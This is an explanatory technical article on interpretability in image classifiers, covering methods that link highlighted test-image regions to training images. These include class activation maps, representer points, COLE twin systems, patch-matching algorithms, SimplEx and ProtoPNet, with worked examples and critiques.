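# Tracing a highlighted image region back to the training images it was learned from

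## The question and the parts of a convolutional network it concerns

An image classifier is a neural network trained on labelled photographs to assign a new photograph to one of a fixed list of classes. Suppose such a network labels a new photograph, the test image, as a zebra. To find out why, a user can compute a saliency map, which is a heatmap that scores each region of the photograph by its importance to the prediction. The map highlights the stripes on the animal's flank, but it does not show which training images the network learned to use stripes from. They may have been photographs of zebras or of unrelated striped objects, and a user who has to trust or repair the classifier would like to know which.

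Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, use much the same example to argue that the two usual kinds of explanation each give half of the answer. Saliency maps are a form of feature attribution, which *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) defines as measuring how the parts of an input affect the output at test time, with the network's parameters fixed. The calculation doesn't use the training set, so a saliency map cannot identify a training image. Training data attribution scores the training examples by their importance to a given prediction and gives the user a ranked list of photographs. But each score applies to a whole photograph, so if the top one shows a zebra, a fence and grass, the score doesn't indicate which of them influenced the prediction.

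Several research groups have tried to trace a highlighted region back to the training data by pairing it with a training image, and often with a region inside that image. Most of their methods use a few quantities inside a convolutional network, the type of classifier that dominated image recognition in the 2010s.

### From a photograph to a class score

A convolutional network processes an image in layers. Each layer slides a set of small filters over the output of the layer before it and records how strongly each filter responds at each position. Another operation sets negative responses to zero, and some layers also shrink the grid by keeping only the largest response in each small neighbourhood. The network learns its filters' values during training rather than having them set by hand. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) examines what the filters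 of one such network respond to. It reports corners and combinations of edge and colour in the second layer, textures such as mesh in the third, dogs' faces and birds' legs in the fourth, and whole objects in the fifth. If a network has anything like a stripe detector, it is a filter, or a combination of filters, somewhere in these layers.

The output of a convolutional layer is a feature map, a grid of height h and width w with a vector of d numbers at each position, one per filter. Each position is a cell. Many papers instead call each filter's own grid a feature map, so that a layer has d of them. In *Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting*, Kenny, Delaney and Keane (2023) treat the whole h×w×d block as one object, which makes regions easier to compare.

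*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced the ResNet family of networks, which reduce an image of 224×224 pixels to a coarse grid of 7×7 cells. Each cell holds 512 numbers in the smaller versions and 2,048 in the larger ones. A cell corresponds only approximately to a square of 32×32 pixels, because stacked convolutions let pixels well outside the square affect the cell. The box that a method draws around a region is therefore a convention and doesn't show exactly which pixels affected the cell.

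The network then has to make one prediction from 49 cells. ResNets first take the mean of all the cells, which gives a single vector of d numbers, the latent vector, that represents the whole image. This step is called global average pooling, and *Network In Network* (2013) proposed it as a replacement for the parameter-heavy layers that earlier networks had at this point. Averaging discards position, so the latent vector records how much stripe response the image contains but not where it is.

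The final layer is linear and has d weights and a constant, called the bias, for each class. To compute a class score, it multiplies each number in the latent vector by the corresponding weight, then adds up the products and the bias. The softmax function turns all the class scores into probabilities that sum to one. ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs on which most of these networks train, has 1,000 classes, so the layer has 1,000 sets of weights.

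### How the training images enter

Training starts from random parameters. The network computes class probabilities for a small batch of training images, and a loss function measures how wrong they are. The usual choice is cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class. This loss is close to zero when that probability is near one, and it grows without limit as the probability falls toward zero. Software then computes the gradient of the loss, which is the rate at which the loss changes with each parameter, and moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this with the next batch. Kaiming He and colleagues trained on 1.28 million images, 256 at a time, for up to 600,000 steps, so each image was used up to about 120 times.

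The question about the stripes is hard to answer because each training step combines the updates from 256 images, and each later step starts from parameters that earlier steps have already changed. Training produces the final parameter values but no record of which image changed which parameter. The images also contribute very unequally, since an image that the network already classifies with confidence has almost no loss left and barely changes the parameters.

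Pretraining is training a network on a large, general image collection, usually ImageNet, to learn filters useful for many tasks. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of images for a specific task, adjusting either all the parameters or only those of the final layer.

Much of the research on tracing features uses two-stage networks like this. Bacha and George fine-tuned a ResNet pretrained on ImageNet for five passes over a set of photographs with 20 kinds of object. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, froze everything except the top layer of a pretrained network and trained that layer on 1,800 pictures of dogs and fish. Training on those pictures set only how much weight each feature gets. The features themselves were learned in pretraining, so searching the 1,800 pictures won't find their source.

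### Scoring the regions of the test image

Because the latent vector is an average, the class score can go back on to the grid without any approximation. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) made this observation in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*. Write c₁, c₂, …, cₙ for the n cells and w for the weights of one class, and leave out the bias. The class score S is the dot product of the weights with the mean cell:

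S = w · (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ) / n

A dot product with a sum is the sum of the dot products, so the same score is also

S = (w·c₁ + w·c₂ + … + w·cₙ) / n

Each cell has its own score, w·c, and the class score is the mean of the cell scores. The grid of cell scores, enlarged to the size of the photograph, is the class activation map (CAM). Zhou and colleagues use sums instead of the means in the formula above, which changes only the scale, and they set the bias to zero because it had almost no effect on classification.

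In an example small enough to work by hand, the feature map has four cells with two numbers each. The first number is the response to stripes and the second is the response to grass. The weights for "zebra" are 1 for stripes and 0.5 for grass.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | (4, 0), cell score 4 | (0, 0), cell score 0 |
| Bottom | (0, 2), cell score 1 | (0, 2), cell score 1 |

The mean of the four cells is the latent vector (1, 1), and the class score is 1×1 + 0.5×1 = 1.5. The mean of the four cell scores is (4 + 0 + 1 + 1)/4, again 1.5. Two thirds of the score comes from the striped cell at the top left, which a heatmap would highlight. The remaining third comes from grass, which a user might well want to ask about too.

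A second image with (1, 1) in all four cells has the same latent vector and class score as the first, but its class activation map is flat, with 1.5 in every cell. The final layer therefore gives both images the same score, although only the first has a strongly striped region. A method that compares only latent vectors can find similar images, but it needs the individual cells to pair their regions.

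The arithmetic is exact but covers only the last feature map. It does not show how the pixels produced the 4 in the top left cell, or guarantee that the bright cells lie on the object. Zhou and colleagues tested how well the bright cells locate the object. They trained networks on class labels alone, drew boxes around the brightest parts of the maps, and scored the boxes in the ImageNet localisation contest, which allows five guesses per image. With some tuning of how they picked the boxes, their error was 37.1%, against 34.2% for an older network trained on boxes drawn by people. They also got better boxes from finer grids, and removed some upper layers to obtain maps of 14×14 cells.

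Three other methods of making saliency maps are common in the literature. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) extends the class activation map to convolutional networks that lack the averaging step. It weights each filter's grid by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that grid, adds the weighted grids together and sets negative totals to zero. Occlusion, as Zeiler and Fergus used it, covers one part of the photograph at a time with a grey square and records how far the probability of the correct class falls. LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), greys out random selections of superpixels (patches of adjoining, similar pixels) and fits a linear model to the network's outputs, whose coefficients are the patches' scores.

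A map from any of these methods can look convincing and be wrong. Bacha and George cite a 2018 study by Adebayo and colleagues, which found that some saliency methods produce much the same map after the experimenter replaces the network's parameters with random ones. Such a map cannot reflect anything the network learned, and a method that starts from it will trace the source of a feature that the network may not use.

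### Match, contribution and removal effect

The claim that a network learned to detect stripes from a certain training image may mean three different things, and each needs its own evidence.

The weakest relation is a match, which means that the trained network represents the training region and the test region in nearly the same way. Kenny and colleagues, for instance, take the highest-scoring cell of the test image and search similar training images for the cell at the smallest distance from it. They describe this cell as the place where the feature was "learned". Their quotation marks are appropriate because the distance is computed from the finished network, and it can be just as small for a photograph that the network never trained on.

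A contribution is the share of the prediction score that a decomposition assigns to a training image, or to a region of it. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018) give a clean example in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*. They add to the loss a penalty on the size of the final-layer weights, λ times the sum of their squares, and train until the gradient for those weights is zero. At that point the penalty exactly balances the pulls of the N training images, and the weights of a class equal a weighted sum of the training images' latent vectors. Put that sum into the formula for the class score, and the score of a test image with latent vector f becomes

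S = α₁(f₁·f) + α₂(f₂·f) + … + α_N(f_N·f)

where f₁ is the latent vector of the first training image, and so on. Each term is the contribution of one training image. The dot product measures similarity. The factor α is the slope of that image's own loss with respect to the class score, divided by −2λN, so it is large for images that the network still gets partly wrong.

A training image that resembles the test image therefore affects the score only if its α is not zero. For example, if a training zebra has the same latent vector as the test image above, (1, 1), their dot product is 2. If α is 0.3, the training zebra contributes 0.6 to the zebra score of 1.5. If the network already classifies that training zebra with near certainty, α is close to zero and so is the contribution. α can also be negative, so a training image of an antelope, with similar features but a different label, lowers the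 zebra score.

The removal effect is the change in the prediction when someone removes the training image, or blanks a region of it, and retrains the network. Koh and Liang ask what would happen "if we did not have this training point". They call retraining for every image prohibitively slow and estimate the effect from gradients instead. For most images the effect will be very small. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that leaving one sample out of a typical training set, which may contain millions, generally does not change the model's overall behaviour much, though it may still matter for a particular test image.

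An everyday example shows that a match, a contribution and a removal effect can each occur without the other two. A child on a walk sees a tree and correctly says it is an oak. Last Sunday she passed another oak that looked almost exactly like it, but nobody remarked on it and she learned nothing from it, so that tree is only a match. Her father and her grandmother had each told her, on different days and without showing her a leaf, that oak leaves have wavy edges. Both lessons contributed to her answer, but neither resembles the tree, and either would have been enough alone, so they are contributions without a removal effect. Her glasses have only a removal effect. They look nothing like an oak and taught her nothing about oaks, but she could not have seen the edges of the leaves without them.

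Koh and Liang found similar cases in a network. They estimated how removing training images would affect the network's ability to recognise one photograph of a fish. By this estimate, some of the most helpful images were of dogs that the network represented quite differently from the fish, so a search for matches would not have returned them. These images can help because a classifier with two classes draws a boundary between them, and an unusual dog near the edge of its class can hold that boundary in place.

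Redundant training data is like the case of the father and grandmother. *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (2026) analyses a model in which training points fall into groups and a single point is enough to cover its group. If every group has at least two points, every point's removal effect is zero. The Shapley value, which averages what a point adds over all the orders in which the points could arrive, still gives each point an equal share of its group's value. For example, if losing a group of three points would lower performance by 0.3, each point gets 0.1. The Shapley value here divides the model's performance rather than the score of one image, but the same logic applies. *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (2026) shows the same thing on a small synthetic dataset, where only the point that was alone in its cluster had any removal effect.

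A linear model from Bacha and George allows an exact comparison between a training example's contribution to a prediction and the effect of removing that example. The rule to learn is y = x₁ + x₂, but all the training examples except one have x₂ = 0, so the one at (0, c) is the only source of information about x₂. They fit the model by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty λ on large weights. For a test point at (0, 1), the prediction is c²/(c² + λ), and all of it comes from that one example. With c = 2 and λ = 1, this is 0.8. Removing the example reduces the prediction to zero, so its contribution equals the effect of removing it. It is also the only example that points in the same direction as the test point. Adding identical copies of the example and applying the same formula gives the following results.

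| Copies of the example | Prediction | Contribution of each copy | Removal effect of one copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.003 |

Every copy matches the test point equally well, however many copies there are. Each copy's contribution shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of copies, and the effect of removing one shrinks much faster, roughly with the inverse square of that number. Few photographs in a real training set are exact copies, but ImageNet has many photographs of striped zebras. A user who removes one of these photographs, retrains the network and sees no change cannot conclude that the network learned nothing from it.

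## Searching the training set for a matching patch

Retraining a network without one zebra photograph is slow and, as the example with the copies shows, may change almost nothing. Comparing photographs takes much less computation. The finished network can turn every training image into a feature map and a latent vector, so a program can search for the training image, or the cell, closest to the test image. Researchers at University College Dublin developed many of these methods, first for whole images and later for regions.

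### Twin systems

Case-based reasoning is an older kind of AI program that handles a new problem by looking up the most similar problems it has stored. Its answers are easy to follow because the program can show the case it used. Kenny and Keane (2019), in *Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning*, pair such a program with a neural network. The network makes the prediction, and a separate nearest-neighbour search over the same dataset retrieves training examples to explain it. The search uses feature weights taken from the network, because similarity depends on which features matter. If location affects the price of a house more than floor space does, the search should look for houses in similar locations. Kenny and Keane call the pair a twin system. Keane and Kenny (2019), in *The Twin-System Approach as One Generic Solution for XAI*, count 21 earlier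 systems of this kind but find only a few papers that seriously examine how best to extract the weights from the network.

Their own answer is COLE, short for Contributions Oriented Local Explanations. In an image classifier, the features are the d numbers in the latent vector x. If w holds the final-layer weights of the class that the network predicts, COLE multiplies the two entry by entry:

c = (x₁w₁, x₂w₂, …, x_d w_d)

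It then looks for the training images whose c is closest to that of the test image. The entries of c and the bias add up to the class score. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) calls this version COLE-HP, after the Hadamard product, the mathematical name for this entry-by-entry multiplication.

The zebra example from the previous section shows the difference this makes. The weights were 1 for stripes and 0.5 for grass, and the test image had the latent vector (1, 1). Suppose the network also labels two training images as zebras. Image A has the latent vector (1, 2), and image B has the latent vector (0.3, 1).

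| | Latent vector | Distance from test image | c | Distance from test image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test image | (1, 1) | | (1, 0.5) | |
| A | (1, 2) | 1.0 | (1, 1) | 0.5 |
| B | (0.3, 1) | 0.7 | (0.3, 0.5) | 0.7 |

A search on latent vectors returns B, whose stripe response is much weaker than the test image's. COLE returns A, which has the same stripe response as the test image and differs only in grass, a feature with half the weight of stripes.

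Kenny and Keane call the entries of c "contributions", meaning the shares of an image's score that come from the image's own features. COLE uses them to find matches in the training set. They do not measure how much a training image contributed to a test image's score, which is what "contribution" means in the previous section.

If several layers lie between the latent vector and the class scores, there is no single w to multiply by. In that case, Kenny and Keane estimate c with DeepLIFT, which passes the class score backwards through the layers and compares each activation with a reference value, which they set to zero. They tested the result by assigning each test image the class of its nearest training image and counting how often this matched the network's prediction. MNIST consists of handwritten digits, Fashion-MNIST of items of clothing, and CIFAR-10 of small photographs in ten classes.

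| Dataset and network | Agreement using latent vectors | Agreement using COLE |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 128 features | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 128 features | 0.952 | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-10, 128 features | 0.811 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10, 1,000 features | 0.783 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10, features from a network pretrained on ImageNet | 0.705 | 0.984 |

The improvement is large, but part of it comes from how the method works. COLE multiplies every image by the weights of the class the network predicts for it, so c already carries information about the prediction. Two images on opposite sides of a class boundary can have nearly the same latent vector and very different values of c. Kenny and Keane also removed the training images the network misclassified. When they left these in, agreement was lower, though the ranking of the methods stayed much the same. High agreement means the neighbours usually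 share the network's prediction, which an explanation by example needs, but agreement can be high whether or not the network learned anything from those neighbours.

The search requires little computing power. Calculating c for the 60,000 images of CIFAR-10 took just under two hours on a laptop, and finding the neighbours of a test image then took less than 0.05 seconds.

### Feature activation maps

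COLE retrieves whole images. To show which part of them matters, Kenny and Keane take the latent feature with the largest entry in c and map where it comes from in the feature map. Write C_ijk for the k-th number in the cell at row i and column j, and W_ijk for the weight that connects it to that latent feature. The value of the feature activation map (FAM) at the cell is

M_ij = C_ij1 W_ij1 + C_ij2 W_ij2 + … + C_ijd W_ijd

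A program computes this map for the test image and each neighbour, then enlarges the maps to image size. A FAM is a narrower version of a class activation map, covering a single latent feature instead of a class score. In one example, the network correctly classifies a handwritten 4, and the maps of the 4 and its three neighbours all highlight the gap at the top. The nearest digit of another class is a 9, which has a line where the 4 has the gap.

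In a ResNet the formula is even simpler. Each latent feature is the average of one filter's responses, so the weights from every other filter are zero and the FAM is that filter's response grid. Comparing the FAMs of two images for the same feature shows where that filter responds in each, but not whether the network as a whole represents the two regions similarly. For example, a filter that responds to stripes may also respond to a window blind.

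Kenny and colleagues (2023) also point out that a FAM cannot separate several distinct parts of an image, and that nobody had compared FAMs with other maps. They propose two algorithms that search for a matching region directly.

### Matching one cell with another

The latent algorithm works on the last feature map of a convolutional network. Its authors took the idea of comparing patches from ProtoPNet, a network that stores training patches as prototypes, and adapted it to networks that already exist. The algorithm has five steps:

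1. Compute the feature map of the test image and a saliency map with one score per cell.
2. Take the cell with the highest score, ω_test, which is a vector of d numbers.
3. Fetch the n training images nearest to the whole test image.
4. Compute the feature map and saliency map of each of these neighbours, and discard every cell whose saliency is not above the neighbour's maximum divided by a constant, α.
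5. Of the cells that remain, return the one closest to ω_test.

With C_(n,i,j) for the cell at row i and column j of neighbour n, and M_(n,i,j) for its saliency, the last two steps amount to solving

minimise ‖ω_test − C_(n,i,j)‖₂ over n, i and j, subject to M_(n,i,j) > max(M_n) / α

The double bars denote ordinary straight-line distance. The user sees two photographs, each with a box around the selected cell. Repeating the search for the second and third most salient cells gives more pairs. In one of the paper's examples, the network misclassifies a leopard as a cheetah, and the search matches three boxes on the leopard to three similar patches of spots and body on cheetahs.

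The saliency condition keeps the search from returning an empty patch just because its vector is close. Suppose the most salient cell of the test image is the striped one from the previous section, (4, 0), and a neighbour has no stripes, only an empty patch of sky with the vector (0, 0) and a strong patch of grass with (0, 5). The sky is at distance 4 and the grass at distance 6.4, so a search without the condition would return the sky. The condition rules out the sky because its saliency is zero. However, if no other neighbour has a better match, the search returns the grass as the match for the stripes. The formula has no maximum distance and always produces a pair, even a poor one, so it is useful to check the distance too.

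The condition has little effect on a good match. For example, a training cell at (3.6, 0.4) is close to the test cell and has a class activation score of 3.8. With α = 5, the value Kenny and colleagues recommend, the search discards this cell only if another cell in the same photograph scores 19 or more.

The choice of neighbours in step 3 limits what the search can find. Kenny and colleagues use 50, and acknowledge that more would be better but slower. A ResNet has 49 cells per image, so the search compares at most 2,450 cells, from 50 of the 1.28 million images in ImageNet. Step 3 picks those 50 for their similarity to the whole test image. For their study with 163 people, the researchers found neighbours with the twin-system method, which favours images with the same predicted class. So even if the network had learned its stripe filter partly from sofas and tents, the search would almost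 certainly return a zebra.

Step 5 also goes back to comparing raw activations. Kenny and Keane introduced COLE because an unweighted distance counts features that hardly affect the class as much as those that decide it. The distance between two cells has the same problem, since the cells may differ in many of their 2,048 numbers without any effect on the zebra score.

### Matching image segments

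The latent algorithm needs a convolutional feature map, which vision transformers, a newer type of image classifier, do not have. The superpixel algorithm needs only a latent vector followed by a linear layer, so it also works for vision transformers.

The algorithm first divides the test image into segments (superpixels) and uses LIME to pick the most important one. It covers the rest of the image, enlarges the segment to the network's input size without changing its proportions, and passes it through the network to get the latent vector ω_test. It then does the same for every segment of the neighbouring training images, producing a latent vector S_(n,i) for segment i of neighbour n.

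The training segments need saliency scores too, but LIME is too slow for this. Kenny and colleagues calculated that running it on all of ImageNet would take more than a year. They instead cover the rest of the training image, pass the segment through the network at its original size and position, and use the score it gets for the class that the network had predicted for the whole image. With M_(n,i) for this score, the search is

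minimise ‖ω_test − S_(n,i)‖₂ over n and i, subject to M_(n,i) > max(M_n) / β

where β does the same job as α. The researchers recommend an infinite β, which lets through every segment with a positive score.

| | Latent algorithm | Superpixel algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | Convolutional | Any with a latent vector before a linear final layer |
| Finding the region in the test image | Class activation map | LIME |
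| Scoring regions in the neighbours | Class activation map | Class score of the segment on its own |
| Recommended setting | α = 5 | β = ∞, about 30 segments per image |
| Time with 10 neighbours, without a graphics processor | About 2 seconds | About 60 seconds |

The latent algorithm is faster because a single pass through the network produces all of a neighbour's cells, while the superpixel algorithm needs two passes for every segment, or about 60 per neighbour. The superpixel algorithm also enlarges each segment to fill the frame. A patch of fur enlarged this way is unlike the photographs the network trained on, so its latent vector may have little to do with the patch's effect in the intact photograph. The latent algorithm avoids this problem because its cells come from intact photographs.

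The paper's main example for this algorithm is a zebra that the network labels as a fence. The search pairs blue background and grass in the zebra photograph with similar segments in fence photographs, and Kenny and colleagues conclude that the network learned to associate both with the class "fence". This shortcut is a reasonable guess, and a user could test it without the training set by replacing the background behind the zebra and checking whether the fence score falls.

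### Mixing several images

Both algorithms return the single best match for each region, but a test image may combine things that no one training image contains. Crabbé, Imrie and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Latent Representations with a Corpus of Examples*, propose a method called SimplEx that explains an image as a mixture. The user chooses a set of examples, the corpus, and SimplEx looks for the weighted average of their latent vectors that comes closest to the latent vector h of the test image:

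minimise ‖h − (w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_C h_C)‖, where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1

Suppose the corpus contains an image of stripes alone, with latent vector (2, 0), and one of grass alone, with (0, 2). Half of each gives (1, 1), the latent vector of the zebra in the grass. The final layer is linear, so the same weights also divide up the class score. The stripes image has a zebra score of 2 and the grass image a score of 1, and half of each adds up to 1.5, the score of the zebra image. Users can judge how far to trust the explanation by the corpus residual, the distance that remains after the minimisation, which is zero here. Neither of the Dublin algorithms has such a built-in measure, though their distances could serve as a rough substitute.

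SimplEx then assigns the mixture to pixels. It starts from a baseline image, changes it gradually into a corpus image, and adds up how much each pixel moves the latent vector along the way. For pixel i of corpus image c, with g for the part of the network that computes the latent vector, this sum is the integrated Jacobian

j = (xᵢᶜ − xᵢ⁰) ∫₀¹ (∂g/∂xᵢ) dt

where xᵢ⁰ is the pixel's value in the baseline and t runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the corpus image. It is a vector, so SimplEx records only how far it points from the baseline's latent vector towards the test image's, as a fraction of the whole distance. If the mixture is exact, these fractions, multiplied by the weights of their images, add up to 1 over all pixels of all corpus images.

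Crabbé and colleagues tested the mixtures on MNIST with a corpus of 1,000 training images. They measured accuracy with R², which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and negative for one that does worse than always guessing the average. SimplEx scored close to 1 with about five corpus images per test image. Averages of the nearest neighbours were less accurate, and adding more neighbours made them worse. They also applied the representer formula from the previous section to the corpus, and its R² for the network's outputs was about −7. This may be partly because the formula is exact only when it sums over the whole training set and training has fully converged.

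To test the pixel scores, they blacked out the highest-scoring pixels in each of 500 corpus images and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. It worsened more than when they blacked out pixels chosen by integrated gradients, an established saliency method, but the difference mostly disappeared when they blacked out many pixels.

SimplEx gives the training side of the match but does not highlight the corresponding region in the test image. Kenny and colleagues add that it becomes computationally difficult beyond simple datasets such as MNIST.

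Crabbé and colleagues trained a network on American patients with prostate cancer, then explained its predictions for British patients as mixtures of other British patients, none of whom were in the training set. They present this as an advantage because a doctor can choose a corpus of familiar patients, and it is useful for that purpose. But it also means that an example can account for much of a representation even if the network never trained on it, so a match doesn't establish where the network learned a feature.

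### Which saliency map to start from

Both Dublin algorithms rely on a saliency map to choose the patch, so Kenny and colleagues compared several maps in their first experiment. They used a fine-tuned ResNet34 for CUB-200, a collection of photographs of 200 kinds of bird, and a pretrained ResNet50 for ImageNet, and tested them on the first 500 validation images. For each image, they selected the region with the highest saliency, keeping its size the same for every method, and measured the model's score for the class it had originally predicted. In the inclusion test, they covered everything except the region, so the score should stay high if the map is good. In the occlusion test, they covered only the region, so a good map should make the score drop.

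The paper compared class activation maps, FAMs, LIME, its own superpixel scores and randomly chosen regions. Superpixels did best in the inclusion tests, especially with more than 30 segments per image. Class activation maps were the most consistent across the tests, and FAMs were somewhat worse. In the occlusion test on ImageNet, every method did poorly, and the superpixel methods did worse than randomly chosen regions.

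Kenny and colleagues offer two explanations for the poor result. First, ImageNet photographs often contain several objects that indicate the class, so covering one small region changes little. Second, a superpixel follows the outline of an object, so covering it leaves a hole in that shape, which the network may still recognise. The other methods cover smoother shapes that distort the object more. If the second explanation is right, the occlusion test partly measures the shape of the covered region, and the poor result is only weak evidence against superpixels.

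The experiment also favored class activation maps in a way that the paper does not discuss. It measured the class score, which in a ResNet is the mean of the cell scores that a class activation map displays. A FAM covers only one of 512 or 2,048 latent features, so the region it highlights may not account for much of the score. The result supports using class activation maps to find regions that matter for the class, but it is weaker evidence against using FAMs to find a particular feature.

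### Sanity checks for saliency maps

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested saliency methods with two checks. In the first, they randomised the network's layers one after another, from the last to the first, and some methods still gave much the same map. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network can only guess on new images, so a map that explains how images relate to their labels should look different from the map of a properly trained network.

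Plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed in both tests, as they should. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the layers, hardly changed when the parameters became random, and neither did its combination with Grad-CAM. Their maps resemble the output of an edge detector, which uses no network or training data. Some other methods gave mixed results. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had become random, so someone looking only at the pictures could easily have missed that the pixels counting for and against the class had changed almost immediately.

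The result for Grad-CAM also applies to the class activation maps that Kenny and colleagues recommend. In a ResNet, the gradient of the class score with respect to each cell in a filter's grid is the filter's final-layer weight divided by the number of cells. Grad-CAM therefore gives the class activation map on a different scale, with negative values set to zero.

Researchers have since found problems with the checks themselves. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the outcome depends on the images. Guided backpropagation passes when the paper uses pictures that contain two objects, only one of which determines the label. The paper concludes that these checks give no reason to prefer plain gradients. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) objects to ranking methods by how much their maps change, because adding noise to a map makes it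 change more without improving it. A network with random upper layers also keeps some of its earlier behaviour, partly because skip connections carry the output of lower layers past the random ones. ResNets have skip connections throughout, so a good map of a partly randomised ResNet should still resemble the original to some extent. The paper recommends using the test only to check whether randomisation affects the map at all. Researchers still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for instance, reports how closely its maps correlate before and after randomisation.

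The same check would also work for the patch search. If a network with random parameters paired mostly the same patches as the trained one, the pairs would reflect similar colours and edges in the photographs rather than anything the network had learned. Neither of Kenny and colleagues' two experiments includes this comparison.

### Covering salient regions in the training images

In their second experiment, Kenny and colleagues tested which values of α and β select regions of the training images that the network needs. For each value, they covered the qualifying regions in the training images, fine-tuned the network on the altered images for 2,500 steps, and measured its accuracy on the test set every 50 steps. If the covered regions mattered, accuracy should fall further than after covering random regions.

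| Dataset | Accuracy after covering salient superpixels | Accuracy after covering random regions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-200 | 45.86% | 61.55% | 15.69 points |
| ImageNet | 65.68% | 68.41% | 2.73 points |

These figures are for an infinite β, which gave the largest differences. For class activation maps, values of α from 3 to 20 gave significantly better results than FAMs or random regions. With covers of matching size, class activation maps again did best of all the methods, and FAMs and superpixels were about equal. The researchers chose α = 5 from the range, also citing earlier work by Zhou and colleagues on class activation maps.

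The effect was substantial on the bird images. Telling 200 kinds of bird apart probably depends on small details such as the colour of a wing, and a photograph with the bird missing is not much use for learning them. On ImageNet, it made little difference which parts of the photographs were missing. The superpixel method covered about 66% of the average image, and accuracy was less than three points lower than with random regions.

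The saliency condition is weak. Kenny and colleagues say that α = 5 selects roughly 66% of the image with class activation maps. If so, around 1,600 of the 2,450 cells in a pool of 50 neighbours meet the condition, and many of them must show ordinary background. The researchers' claim that α ensures that the matched region is "critical to the classification" therefore seems too strong.

The network had already trained on the uncovered photographs, so the fine-tuning experiment measures how much it forgets, which may differ from how much it would have failed to learn in the first place. To check that forgetting happens at all, Kenny and colleagues covered the training images completely, and after 2,500 steps the network's accuracy had fallen to chance. But fine-tuning on blank images with labels could ruin a network in ways other than erasing the features it had learned from the covered regions.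 The researchers themselves advise treating the results "with some caution". They used one architecture for each dataset because the data took so long to gather, about two months on two V100 graphics processors.

### Whether a match shows where the network learned a feature

Kenny and colleagues sometimes put "learned" in quotation marks, but they also describe their algorithms as linking parts of a test image to "where they were learned from in the training data". Keane and Kenny similarly conclude that a network misclassified a handwritten 6 as a 0 because it had trained on zeros that look very much like sixes. Their evidence is that the three training images nearest to the 6 are zeros of this kind.

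The search itself does not support the claim that the network learned the highlighted region from the matching training image. As discussed in the previous section, a photograph that the network never trained on can match just as closely. The saliency conditions do not help, because they too use only the finished network, not the loss on a training image or the gradient it produced.

Pretraining causes the same difficulty for the CUB-200 network as it did in Koh and Liang's dog and fish experiment. The network may have learned its striped-wing feature entirely from pretraining images, but the search can only return bird photographs from CUB-200.

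A match does have some value as evidence, because the two factors in the representer formula are similarity and how strongly the training image still pulls on the class weights. An ambiguous zero that looks like a 6 may well be one the network found hard to fit, so it could have had a large influence on the mistake. Keane and Kenny may be right about their example, but to show it, they would need to measure the second factor or retrain the network.

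The second experiment by Kenny and colleagues is the only one of the two that changes the training data, but it does not fill this gap. The researchers covered regions in bulk across the training images and measured accuracy over the whole test set, without singling out a test image or using the distance between two cells. The experiment therefore supports the saliency condition, which decides which regions the search may consider, but does not test the minimisation that picks one of them. Testing the minimisation would require covering the regions matched to a given test image, retraining, and comparing the change in the prediction for that image with the change after covering equally salient regions that match less well.

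## Networks that store training patches and compare against them

A patch found by searching the training set has no effect on the prediction it explains, because the search starts after the network has computed its class scores. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) presents ProtoPNet, the network that inspired the latent algorithm, which makes the comparison while computing its scores. ProtoPNet stores vectors called prototypes and scores a new photograph only by how closely the photograph's cells resemble them.

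### From cells to class scores

ProtoPNet keeps the convolutional layers of an existing network such as a ResNet, adds two small convolutional layers, and puts a prototype layer where the averaging step would be. In the main experiment, on the bird photographs of CUB-200, the feature map has 7×7 cells of 128, 256 or 512 numbers. Each of the 200 species has 10 prototypes, which makes 2,000 in total, and each prototype is a vector of the same length as a cell. The network scores a photograph in four steps:

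1. Compute the squared distance between a prototype p and each of the 49 cells z.
2. Turn each distance into a similarity, s = log((‖z − p‖² + 1) / (‖z − p‖² + ε)), where ε is a small positive constant that keeps s finite.
3. Keep only the highest of the 49 similarities.
4. Once every prototype has its similarity, multiply the 2,000 values by the weights of a class and add them up to get the class score.

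The logarithm rewards very close matches. With ε = 0.0001, for example, the formula gives these values:

| Squared distance | Similarity |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9.2 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 |
| 0.1 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 0.7 |

One of the paper's examples is a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker. The bird's head has a similarity of 6.5 to one prototype of that species, and its wing has a similarity of 4.4 to another. At the initial weight of 1, these similarities add 10.9 points to the woodpecker score. Step 3 keeps one cell instead of averaging all of them, so each amount comes from comparing one cell of the test image with one prototype.

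### Training and projection

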